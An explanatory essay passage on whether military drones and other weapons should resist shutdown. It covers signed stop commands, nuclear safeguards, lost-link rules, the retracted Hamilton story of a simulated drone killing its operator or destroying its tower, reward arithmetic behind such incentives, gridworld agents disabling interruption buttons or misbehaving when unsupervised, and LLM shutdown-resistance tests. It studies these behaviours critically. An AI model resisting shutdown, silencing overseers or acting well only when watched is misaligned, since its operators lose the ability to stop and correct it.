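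The chance of a mistake weakens the claim that a switch is least useful where the enemy is trying hardest, because jamming, smoke and decoys make it harder for a weapon to identify its target. If they raise *p* to 0.10, a drone that ignores stop commands is worth 9 − 10 = −1 on average, so the commander shouldn't launch it. A drone that obeys is worth 8(1 − *q*), which is positive unless the enemy stops every mission. The drone that ignores commands breaks even at *p* = *V*/(*V* + *L*), or about 9 percent. Above that, even a forged stop command does more good than harm on average.

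The example treats *q* as fixed, but an enemy who learns that forged commands work will send more of them. A drone that obeys every command might do well in its first month and badly by its sixth. The designer therefore has good reason to look for a way to tell forged commands from genuine ones.

### Checking who sent the command

A digital signature is one way for the drone to check that a stop command is genuine. The command post holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a code for each message. The drone carries a matching public key, which can be used to check the code but not to produce one, so an enemy who takes the drone apart doesn't learn how to sign commands. Each message also needs a serial number or a time, or the enemy could record a genuine stop command and replay it later.

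A machine that tolerates shutdown need not stop for whoever reaches the switch. The designer can make the reward function tolerant of shutdown and decide separately which signals should trigger it. Early research on safe interruption allowed for this. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong say the aim is to make a machine interruptible "just in the ways specified by the designers", not "by anyone at any time", and they mention a digitally signed message as one possible trigger.

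Even a poor check helps a lot in the worked example. Suppose the enemy sends forged commands to 80 percent of the drones. Obeying every command is then worth only 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. A check that accepts one forgery in 20 and wrongly rejects one genuine command in ten lowers *q* to 0.04 and *r* to 0.81, and obeying only the commands that pass is worth about 8.2. Ignoring every command is still worth 4.5.

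Authentication has limits, however. An enemy may steal the private key, bribe someone who has it or overrun the command post. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that an agent could itself disable a stop button that depends on checked messages, by getting the private key and building a fake control centre that sends the correct messages. An agent would do this only if it gained something by disabling the button, so a designer needs a shutdown-tolerant reward function as well as authentication.

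A signature also can't ensure that a shutdown command arrives. One response is to make the weapon require regular signed permission to continue, and stop when that permission runs out. An enemy can't forge the permission but can jam it, which stops the weapon where the enemy wants. If the weapon is instead designed to continue without a signal, jamming takes away its operators' ability to stop it. Cryptography can't avoid this choice, because no message gets through when the signal is jammed.

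Some future machines may have to rely on weaker evidence of who is giving an order, such as a voice, a uniform or whether the order makes sense. If training rewards such a machine for completing missions, it scores higher whenever it classes a command that would hinder the mission as forged, so training will tend to produce a machine that rejects genuine commands. The designer can reduce this risk by putting the authenticity check in a small separate module that the mission reward doesn't train, as Carey recommended for off switches in general.

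### An enemy who wants the weapon to keep going

The argument for an exception assumes that the enemy wants to stop the weapon. Sometimes an enemy would gain more by keeping it running, for instance if false sensor readings had sent it towards troops on its own side.

In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) study an adversary who corrupts what an agent perceives, and so can lead it into situations where its operator can't interrupt it. This adversary doesn't forge stop commands. Earlier work, including the off-switch game, had considered only an agent and its operator.

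Their small example has three places, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two actions, *a* and *b*. The operator can interrupt the agent only at *y*. From there, action *a* takes it to *z*, where action *b* earns 16 points and brings it back. Doing *a* at *z* loses 30 points and leaves the agent stuck there. A well-trained agent therefore does *a* at *y* and *b* at *z*. The adversary makes *z* look like *y*, so the agent does *a* at *z*, loses 30 points and gets stuck where nobody can interrupt it.

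An agent that occasionally chooses the other action will escape, after 20 steps on average if it does so one step in 20. But this randomness hurts the agent's performance when there is no adversary, because it will sometimes do *a* at *z* by chance. If it acts randomly often enough, it does better to go to *x* instead, where it can earn 15 points with less to lose. Åslund and colleagues conclude that the more reliably an agent follows its best plan, the less likely it is to escape a danger that an adversary has created.

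They illustrate this with a driverless car that listens to traffic reports on the radio. An adversary broadcasts false reports of jams until the only attractive route is a small forest road, where an ambush is waiting. A car that sometimes picks another route is harder to ambush, though it will sometimes arrive late. The adversary could also manipulate the operator, for example by adding faster music to the car's playlist to make her less inclined to slow it down. A digital signature wouldn't help here, because an operator who has been fooled doesn't send a stop command.

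Åslund and colleagues also describe agents that keep some randomness but still respond reliably to interruptions. In one design, the agent ranks its possible actions and chooses each rank with a set probability. The probability falls to zero for the worst ranks, so the agent doesn't try actions such as driving off a cliff. They prove that such agents can be resilient to an adversary without learning to avoid interruption.

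The proofs cover only idealised environments with finitely many situations, and the paper reports no experiments. The guarantee against unsafe actions applies only while the environment is "susceptible", meaning the adversary hasn't yet corrupted the agent's perception. Once the attack begins, the agent could still drive off a cliff that it mistakes for a road. Randomness would also be hard to accept in a weapon's choice of target, though it might be acceptable in its choice of route.

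Weapons that keep learning in the field pose a further difficulty. To ensure enough exploration, both this method and Orseau and Armstrong's let the agent ignore some interruptions early on. With the constant in Orseau and Armstrong's formula set to 1, an agent that has been in a situation 100 times still ignores one interruption in ten there. Åslund and colleagues have a faster schedule for some agents that lowers this to about one in a hundred. Either rate seems too high for a machine carrying a warhead, so this kind of learning should end before anyone arms it.

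A designer who makes a weapon resist shutdown to frustrate the enemy would therefore help an adversary who wants a weapon that its own side can't stop. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* also considers attacks that make an agent interfere with its own stop button. It regards silently disabling the button as the most dangerous result for most agents, and it recommends making the button as hard as possible to disable.

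### Shutdown in some circumstances

A better approach is to specify when a machine should accept shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) does this by rewriting Thornley's version of the problem. The task becomes designing an agent that shuts down on request in circumstances *C*, doesn't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad also replaces the button with any kind of request and drops the rule against causing one's own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

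Thorstad is interested in catastrophes that threaten humanity's survival or future, and he doesn't discuss weapons. But he says it isn't clear that resisting shutdown would be undesirable in every task. This leaves room for an exception, but its size depends on how a designer defines *C*.

It is better to define *C* as the cases in which the weapon's own side has sent the stop command than as the cases in which the mission is a mistake. A drone can check who sent the command without assessing the target again. If *C* depended on the mission being a mistake, the drone would have to recognise the mistake before it accepted the command, so one that had classified a hospital as a barracks would reject the command and attack. Under the better definition, the drone will sometimes abandon a sound mission because its commander is wrong. In the worked example, if she wrongly stops one in ten sound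 missions, the limit on *q* falls only from 0.50 to 0.44.

Defined this way, *C* also applies to ordinary robots. The designer of an armed drone lets only a few people with a key use the off switch, but doesn't give the drone a reason to resist them.

Thorstad also objects that some shutdown-tolerant designs make machines less useful. He describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown by three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button and collect both available coins. An agent trained by the method that Thornley and his co-authors propose chooses the length of the game at random, so it often misses a coin. The longer game could contain any number of coins, so there is no limit to how much the agent could lose. This would be a drawback for a reconnaissance drone that could usefully extend its flight. It matters less for an armed drone,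 whose commanders would rarely want it to decide for itself to stay active longer than planned.

### Intelligence robots and capture

Intelligence robots pose a different problem, because their owners often care more about what a robot carries than about the robot itself. Lin and Ford consider it an advantage that military robots have no instinct of self-preservation to make them act out of fear. But they also write that "[c]learly we should not allow robots to be captured", and warn that an enemy could target an undefended robot, which is likely to contain critical technology and classified data.

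Lin and Ford are less sure how to prevent it. A robot could destroy itself, but doing so at the wrong time and place might injure people and cause an international crisis. It could try to escape, but it might run down a child on the way. Repellent spray, Tasers and rubber bullets are meant to be non-lethal, but they sometimes kill people.

The worked example shows why a designer might want a spy robot to ignore stop commands. Suppose the harm from a mistaken mission is only 10, because the robot is unarmed, but a forged stop command also lets the enemy collect the robot and its recordings, which adds a loss of 30. Obeying is then better only while *q* is below about 0.011, so the case for ignoring stop commands looks stronger than it did for the weapon.

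However, most of the extra loss comes from what the robot does when it stops. If it halts where it is, the enemy can pick it up. If it erases its recordings and sinks in deep water, or flies home, the enemy gets much less, and the limit on *q* rises back towards 0.048. The designer can therefore reduce the loss from a forged command without making the robot resist genuine ones.

Capture is also a reason not to make a general exception for military and intelligence robots. Once the enemy has caught the robot, its owners may want it to wipe its memory or disable itself permanently. A robot scored by hours of video has a reason to resist this too, because if there is even a small chance that it will escape and film again, it scores higher on average by staying intact.

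It is hard to write rules for what an armed robot should do when captured. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014), a proposal by an independent researcher in Nairobi, suggests that the robot should disarm itself if people who aren't hostile capture it, and destroy itself if hostile forces do. If it mistook a farmer who found it in a field for an enemy, it could kill him. The proposal also has one rule that disarms a robot when it can no longer move and another that destroys it in the same situation. When two rules apply at once, the protocol cancels both and waits for new information. As written, a robot stuck in a ditch might therefore do neither and remain armed until somebody found it.

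A self-destruct rule is also an off switch that the enemy may be able to use. If a robot destroys itself whenever its sensors indicate capture, the enemy only has to imitate a capture, perhaps by throwing a net over it and blocking its radio. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because the trigger comes from the robot's own sensors and not from a message. This risk is a reason to prefer erasing data to setting off explosives, since the owners would then lose some recordings in a false alarm, but nobody nearby would be injured.

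Lin and Ford also imagine one side capturing the other's robot, reprogramming it and returning it to work secretly against its owners. They mention, too, robots sold with back-door chips that could later let the maker take control. In either case the owners would need to stop their own robot, and any resistance to shutdown that its designer had built in against the enemy would make that harder.

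## How armed forces stop their own weapons

If the argument for an exception were correct about what designers want, armed forces would build weapons that are hard to switch off, especially where the enemy is most active. They have had to decide many times how easy a weapon should be to switch off. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case, because making them too easy or too hard to switch off could be catastrophic.

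### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the proper authority orders its use, even after a surprise attack has destroyed the capital, and it must not work at any other time. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado calls this the always/never dilemma. The political scientist Peter Feaver has analysed it extensively. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, he and Geers point out that many measures that help with "always" make "never" harder to guarantee, and vice versa. They add a third demand, that civilians keep control of the weapons.

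Coded locks help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An American permissive action link requires someone to enter the correct code before a warhead will arm, and War on the Rocks describes its purpose as keeping warheads safe in transit and storage. A thief or a mutinous crew could hold a locked warhead without being able to use it. The lock is an off switch that is set to off by default, so an enemy could disable the weapon by keeping the code from reaching its crew.

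Officers responsible for making sure that nuclear weapons would always fire when ordered had reason to dislike coded locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. American missile submarines, which can be out of contact for long periods, had no such locks during the Cold War.

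Presidents also prepared for losing contact with their commanders by giving orders in advance, a practice called pre-delegation. In 1957 Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances if there was no time to reach him, and he wrote parts of the instructions himself. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. Pre-delegation meant that an enemy gained much less by cutting communications with Washington.

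But pre-delegation and coded locks work against each other. A commander who is supposed to act when all communications have failed must already hold everything needed for a valid launch order, so he could make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation favours "always" at the expense of both "never" and civilian control. They find the case for it much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles, which must be used quickly and might do less damage if fired without permission. A drone that is allowed to attack without a radio link resembles a commander with pre-delegated authority, because it can't depend on a last-minute code from outside.

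### Missiles without a recall

Land-based nuclear missiles generally can't be called back after launch, although the technology to stop one exists. When the US Air Force test-fires a Minuteman III from California, the missile carries a radio receiver and explosive charges so that safety officers can destroy it if something goes wrong, as they did over the Pacific in November 2023. Missiles on alert don't carry this equipment.

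The usual explanation for leaving remote destruct systems off ballistic missiles is similar to the argument for exempting military robots from accepting shutdown. An enemy who obtained the destruct code could stop an entire salvo in flight. A ballistic missile steers by internal instruments, so it has no radio link to jam, and a destruct receiver would add one. The added parts could also fail and destroy the missile by accident. Some people also worry that leaders who believed they could undo a launch would order one on weaker evidence.

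These reasons are serious but not decisive. In the worked example with an enemy, a forged command led to the loss of one drone, whereas a stolen destruct code could lead to the loss of hundreds of missiles, so even a small chance of theft matters. But a mistaken launch would also do far more harm than a mistaken drone strike, which is a reason to want a way to stop missiles after launch. The physicist Sherman Frankel argued for one in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). If each missile had its own code, a thief who stole one code could destroy only one missile.

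Nuclear bombers follow the opposite rule. From the late 1950s, American bombers sent towards the Soviet Union on warning of an attack were to fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue, so jamming their radios would have sent them home. The difference makes some sense, because a bomber flies for hours, which leaves time to discover a false alarm, whereas a missile arrives in about half an hour.

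The Air Force therefore accepted a weapon that an enemy could stop by jamming in one case and refused it in the other. It didn't need a weapon that resists its own side's commands in either case, because a missile without a receiver cannot receive commands.

### Stopping a conventional weapon

Crews can stop many conventional weapons after launch. A laser-guided bomb flies towards a spot of laser light, so the person aiming the laser can move the spot to open ground while the bomb is falling. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles have a satellite link that lets controllers send them to a different target. The maker of the Switchblade, a small loitering munition, advertises a "wave-off" that lets the operator break off an attack. An ordinary satellite-guided bomb, however, has no data link, so nobody can redirect it after release.

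Some weapons could attack without a person's approval, but their users choose to require it. Tan, citing a 2023 interview with the chief executive of the American company Anduril, writes that its Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone. But once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator decides whether it attacks or aborts. This is the company's description of its own product. Still, a manufacturer would be unlikely to advertise the operator's power to abort if resistance to being stopped were as valuable as the argument for an exception suggests.

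A weapon can also stop itself without receiving a message. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines required an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. It also banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. A 1996 agreement requires at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Britain's Brimstone missile can search a set area for vehicles and destroy itself if it finds none.

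An enemy can't easily exploit a time limit, because there is no command to forge or jam. But the limit depends on a guess made before launch. Tan describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. It's unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, even within the area they were told to search. The limits on time and area still hold, but the facts behind the commander's decision have changed.

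### What a drone does when the link fails

Feaver and Geers note that naval commanders used to sail with orders covering what to do while no message could reach them. A drone's lost-link rule has the same purpose. Its operators choose the rule before take-off, and each option gives the enemy something different:

| On losing its link, the drone | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
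| returns to base | The attack stops | It may get lost or cross other aircraft's paths |
| circles and waits | The attack stops while jamming and fuel last | It may run out of fuel over a town |
| lands where it is | The attack stops, and the enemy may capture the drone | A live warhead may be left on the ground |
| continues to a target that a person selected | Little | Nobody can call off the attack if the situation changes |
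| searches for its own target | Little | Nobody can veto its choice of target |

The rule that seems safest, returning to base, works only if the drone can correctly determine its position. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost undamaged American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed its link, which made it head home on autopilot, then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's account remains unconfirmed. If it is true, digitally signing stop commands would not have helped, because the Iranians imitated navigation satellites rather than the drone's commanders.

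The rule sometimes fails. In September 2009 operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down before it could leave Afghan airspace. A designer might reasonably want a drone that dodges missiles, but such a drone would have been harder to stop in this way. This qualifies the earlier conclusion that resistance to physical attack is harmless to a weapon's own side, because shooting the weapon down may be the only way to stop it when every command has failed.

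### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 text limited only time. Scharre takes the new wording to mean that the department can't field an autonomous weapon unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the testing requirement is now weaker, because the older text required tests to "ensure" these results.

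This rule requires the weapon to stop itself when it passes its limits, but it doesn't give a person the power to stop it earlier. Only operator-supervised weapons must let someone end an attack that is under way. For other weapons, the wording doesn't require the deactivation procedures to work after launch. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter expressing concern about a hurried revision, summarised the directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". That is accurate if termination includes the weapon breaking off an attack on its own.

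The older Department of Defense text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen. The 2023 text has no equivalent rule. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only in its definition of "failure", and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in general.

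The practical change may be smaller than it looks. Under both versions, a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact generally needs approval from senior officials. But the old rule applied to how the drone was built, while the exemption from senior review now depends on how its makers intend it to function. A drone that might pick a new target because of an unintended software flaw would have broken the old rule, but under the new text it is subject only to the general duty to minimise failures.

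The 2023 definition of failure reflects the always/never dilemma. Under this definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The department thus accepts some chance of an unwanted attack in order to have a weapon that works.

In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The requirement to end an attack that goes beyond its limits still applies, but the senior officials don't check the design. Outsiders have little chance of checking it either. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

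### The "governable" principle

The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The last is that AI should be "governable". The Pentagon said it would design AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

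The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had called in its *AI Principles supporting document* for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The adopted version leaves out "human or automated", so it doesn't specify who or what must be able to stop the system. A drone that shuts itself down when its sensors give conflicting readings could satisfy it, and so could one with a radio-controlled switch.

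"Unintended behavior" clearly covers a gun that fires in the wrong direction. It less clearly covers a missile flying exactly as planned towards a building that its commander has just learned is a hospital, or towards troops who agreed to a ceasefire ten minutes ago. In those cases the weapon is behaving as intended, but its own side no longer wants the strike. The principle is mainly a commitment about malfunctions, although commanders also need to be able to stop weapons that are working correctly.

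An operator also has to notice unintended behaviour in time to deactivate the system, which is unlikely if the operator isn't watching it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them weapons. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A 2021 memo encourages such monitoring, but the review's director stressed that the memo isn't binding. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

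The White House memorandum of June 2026 addresses who besides the government might control a weapon's off switch. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A software company that can turn off a weapon remotely creates much the same risk as an enemy with a stolen key. Such contracts would restrict suppliers' access to the switch but leave the government able to use it.

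### Jamming and the last stretch of flight in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has strained the link between drone and operator more than any earlier war. A small attack drone typically sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target by hand. The link is weakest near the end of the flight, because the people under attack often have a jammer beside them and because hills, trees and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

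Onboard guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen. The software stores the target's appearance, locates it in each new video frame, and steers to keep it centred. If the signal disappears, the drone keeps flying towards the target. Tan reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups, while the drones could correct their flight after losing the signal and detonate without a further command. Earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target without a link.

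The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), an earlier report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She estimated that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the middle of those ranges, a hit takes about seven manually flown drones, or between one and two autonomously guided ones. Guided drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought roughly 10,000 of them and made close to two million drones in all.

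These broad estimates are almost two years old, and hit rates vary with the weather, the pilot and the jamming. Hit rates measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether it was right to attack that target. Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but that figure covers all types of drone, so it can't be used to judge onboard guidance.

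Onboard guidance makes the drone more accurate but takes away some of the operator's power to abort. Jamming works as a crude off switch for everyone near the target if the drone has no onboard guidance, but a guided drone continues its attack after the link fails, and the pilot can't stop it. If the link fails 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour hits 18 seconds later. In that time an ambulance could pull up beside the target, or the soldiers around it could surrender. The software might also lose sight of the marked truck behind smoke and start tracking a similar one next to it.

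A person still selects the target, so the drone remains semi-autonomous, but the decision comes earlier and becomes final when the link fails. This loss of control is much less serious than with a drone that searches for its own target, as Russia's V2U reportedly can, because the pilot has seen what the drone will hit. The time without control is also short. A designer could reduce the risk further by having the drone climb away if the picture stops matching the stored target, although it would then need a safe place to crash.

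Besides onboard guidance, both sides counter jamming with drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jammers can't interrupt the signal in the fibre, so the pilot sees clear video until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The fibre limits range, adds weight and can snag or break. But the popularity of these drones matters for the argument about exceptions, because they work despite jamming and the operator can still stop them.

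### Nine deaths at Lohatla

An off switch can also fail with no enemy present. On 12 October 2007, a South African army unit was firing anti-aircraft guns in an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, when one of them, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, swung round and fired into the soldiers nearby, killing nine and wounding 14. Noah Shachtman's *Robot Cannon Kills 9, Wounds 14* (2007), in *Wired*, cites local press accounts that the gun jammed and then fired uncontrollably, and that an officer tried and failed to stop it.

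It is doubtful that the accident belongs in lists of killings by autonomous weapons, where it often appears. A military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, although the gun was computerised and could aim automatically, and early reports had raised the possibility of a software fault. Nothing suggests that the gun identified the soldiers as targets or that any program acted to keep it running.

Speed was part of the problem. Each barrel could fire about 550 rounds a minute, or about 18 a second for the two together. Someone who took two seconds to understand what was happening and reach a switch would have been too late to stop more than 35 shells. The crew of a ship's close-in defence gun has no more time than this to react.

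A better safeguard would have been one that didn't need a person to react, such as steel stops to keep the barrels from turning towards the crews. This is another limit on where the gun can fire, built into the mount, and it works whether the fault is in the software, the motor or a pin.

### Which parts of the argument survive

Armed forces do leave out an off switch when they think an enemy could use it, so the argument for an exception is right that enemy interference can make a designer give up some control. The clearest case is nuclear missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch, and a milder one is onboard guidance in Ukraine. In both cases, the weapon has little time left and its own side is unlikely to get a stop command through. In the worked example, obeying commands was also least valuable under these conditions.

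Its conclusion about the design of the machine is much weaker. None of these weapons needs a motive to stay on, because engineers leave out the receiver, lock it with a code or program a rule for lost links, none of which requires rewarding the weapon for avoiding shutdown. They usually keep a way to call the weapon back when time and communications allow, as with bombers, cruise missiles and larger loitering munitions. Otherwise, they often rely on a limit set in advance.

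The argument also rests mainly on the enemy's wish to stop a weapon, but armed forces have repeatedly spent money and accepted delays to guard against their own mistakes. A locked warhead is less certain to work in a war, and the bombers' rule meant that an enemy could turn them back with a jammer. American commanders disliked some of these safeguards, and may have evaded one by setting a code to zeros, but governments imposed them anyway.

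## Whether a weapon rewarded for its mission would resist its own side

A designer who accepts the argument for an exception might give a drone an incentive to stay on by training it in simulated missions where an enemy jams it, forges commands and tries to shoot it down. The designer would score the drone only for reaching its target. Every attempt to stop it during training would come from the enemy, and it would score higher each time it defeated one. If its own commander later ordered it to stop, its training would have included no case in which stopping raised its score.

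*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agents in general. Developers want agents to persist, because one that gives up at the first setback is useless for long tasks. But an agent that persists through everything may treat a shutdown order as another obstacle.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI Test and Operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that had to find surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them. A human operator had to approve each attack and sometimes refused, even when the drone had correctly identified a site. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from its objective. He said that when it was then trained to lose points for killing the operator,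 it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop its attacks. *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*, published by The War Zone, reprints the society's summary of the talk.

The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation*. He also said the Air Force had never tested any weaponised AI in this way, either in reality or in simulation, and an Air Force spokeswoman said the same. Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible, and said nobody would need to run the experiment to see that.

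The story is therefore no evidence of how any drone has behaved. It is an argument about incentives, which a little arithmetic can check.

### Why the penalty moves the problem

Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids it to attack three of them. If the drone obeys, it scores 70. If it kills the operator first and then attacks all ten, it scores 100, minus perhaps 5 points for the lost time. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that 95 to 45, so obeying scores higher. But if the drone destroys the tower instead, it also loses 5 points for time but incurs no penalty, so it can still score 95.

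If the operator refuses *n* sites worth *V* points each, silencing her gains the drone *nV* points. The drone does better by silencing her if any way of doing so has a combined cost and penalty below *nV*. Each penalty affects only the action that the designer thought of. If the designer penalizes destroying the tower, the drone could still cut the link by attacking relay aircraft, disabling its own receiver, or flying behind hills that block the signal. The size of the penalty also matters. If the operator refused six sites instead of three, killing her would again be the better choice, by 45 points to 40.

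The story also assumes that the drone may attack when it hears nothing from its operator, which puts the human "on the loop," able to veto attacks but not required to approve them. If the operator must approve each attack, the drone gains nothing by destroying the tower, because it can no longer get permission to attack. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed a human's final go-ahead, so The War Zone reasonably asked whether it could rewrite its own limits. Without some such ability, it would have had reason to protect the operator, whose approval it needed to score.

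Different rules give these results for the same ten sites:

| Rule | Score if the drone respects refusals | Score if it destroys the tower | What it could still gain by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed; silence counts as permission | 70 | 95 | silencing the operator |
| The same, with 50 points off for killing the operator | 70 | 95 | silencing her in some other way |
| 10 points per site destroyed; a lock prevents attacks without approval | 70 | −5 | getting round the lock, or getting more approvals |
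| 10 points only for destroying approved sites | 70 | −5 | getting more approvals |
| 10 points per site destroyed or refused | 100 | 95 | looking for sites she will refuse |
| 10 points per site correctly identified, attacked or not | 100 | 95 | staying in the air longer |

The rules that depend on approval make the operator useful to the drone, but they also reward it for getting her to say yes. Training could then favour reports that make a doubtful site look certain. Giving the drone the same points when she refuses, a form of the compensation described earlier, instead rewards it for getting her to say no, since it earns the points without having to attack.

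Scoring the drone on how many sites it identifies correctly looks like the best way to deal with refusals, provided that people can establish afterwards what each site was and that other software carries out the attack. But the drone would still have a reason to resist a recall, because going home early means identifying fewer sites. The designer could instead score the proportion it identifies correctly, though the drone might then report only the easiest sites.

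The War Zone also asked why the designers would take points off for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible, for example with a geographic limit. No number of missile sites can outweigh a hard limit. An exclusion zone around the drone's own base would protect the operator and the tower. It wouldn't protect a relay aircraft outside the zone, so the designer still needs a reward under which the drone gains nothing by cutting the link.

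### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Another fault in awarding points for destroying missile sites is that destroying a particular site is only a means to an end. Air forces attack air defences so that other aircraft can fly safely.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this confusion can turn out. The agent in the paper spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0 points. It can occasionally move to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point, and from there to a valuable goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the agent has a one-in-100 chance at each step of leaving the ordinary state. Going to the goal whenever possible then earns an average of about 0.19 points per step. But if the designer encourages the agent by giving it 1 point in the intermediate state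 instead of deducting 1, it can earn 1 point per step by staying there permanently, compared with about 0.21 by continuing to the goal. The agent therefore stays and, by the designer's real standard, loses 1 point at every step, the worst possible result.

The danger is greatest when the goal is rarely achieved and the means is easy to repeat. Opening a safe route for aircraft happens once and ends the drone's work, but an enemy can keep replacing destroyed launchers. A drone that earns points for each launcher it destroys might score more by leaving alone the radar that makes them dangerous. It would also miss out on points if its commander called it home because the route was already safe.

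Marklund and colleagues apply this to shutdown itself. If a designer rewards steps towards shutting down, the machine may stay on to keep collecting the reward. A drone that earns points for acknowledging a recall, turning for home and making its warhead safe might score more by repeating these steps than by landing.

### A button in a simulated warehouse

Several years before Hamilton's talk, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) studied a simple version of the problem, without weapons, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the points it earns. Their simulated robot crosses a small warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. At one spot on the direct route, the robot has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted and held in place, still losing points, until step 100. A longer route takes it over a button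 that disables the interruption.

If the direct route took 10 steps and the detour 14, the direct route would be worth about −30 on average and the detour 36. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to press the button. A second score, which the robot never sees, measures what its designers want. It counts only the runs without an interruption, so the direct route gets 40 and the detour 36.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to use the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts for off-policy methods, but only after a small change to its code. The change made it learn from the move it actually made when an interruption overrode it, instead of the move it had proposed. Both programs were scored by the same rules, so a reward that favours resistance doesn't always produce it, and a detail of the training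 can determine whether a program resists.

In another of their tests, taking a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. The supervisor was there half the time, and the robot could tell when. Both programs learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. A drone can usually tell whether its communications link is working, so it could learn to behave well only while someone can see it.

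### Language models told to stop

Both of those programs were small and old. More recent experiments use large language models that can run commands on a computer. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, running more than 100,000 trials in total. Partway through the series, each model was told that requesting another problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

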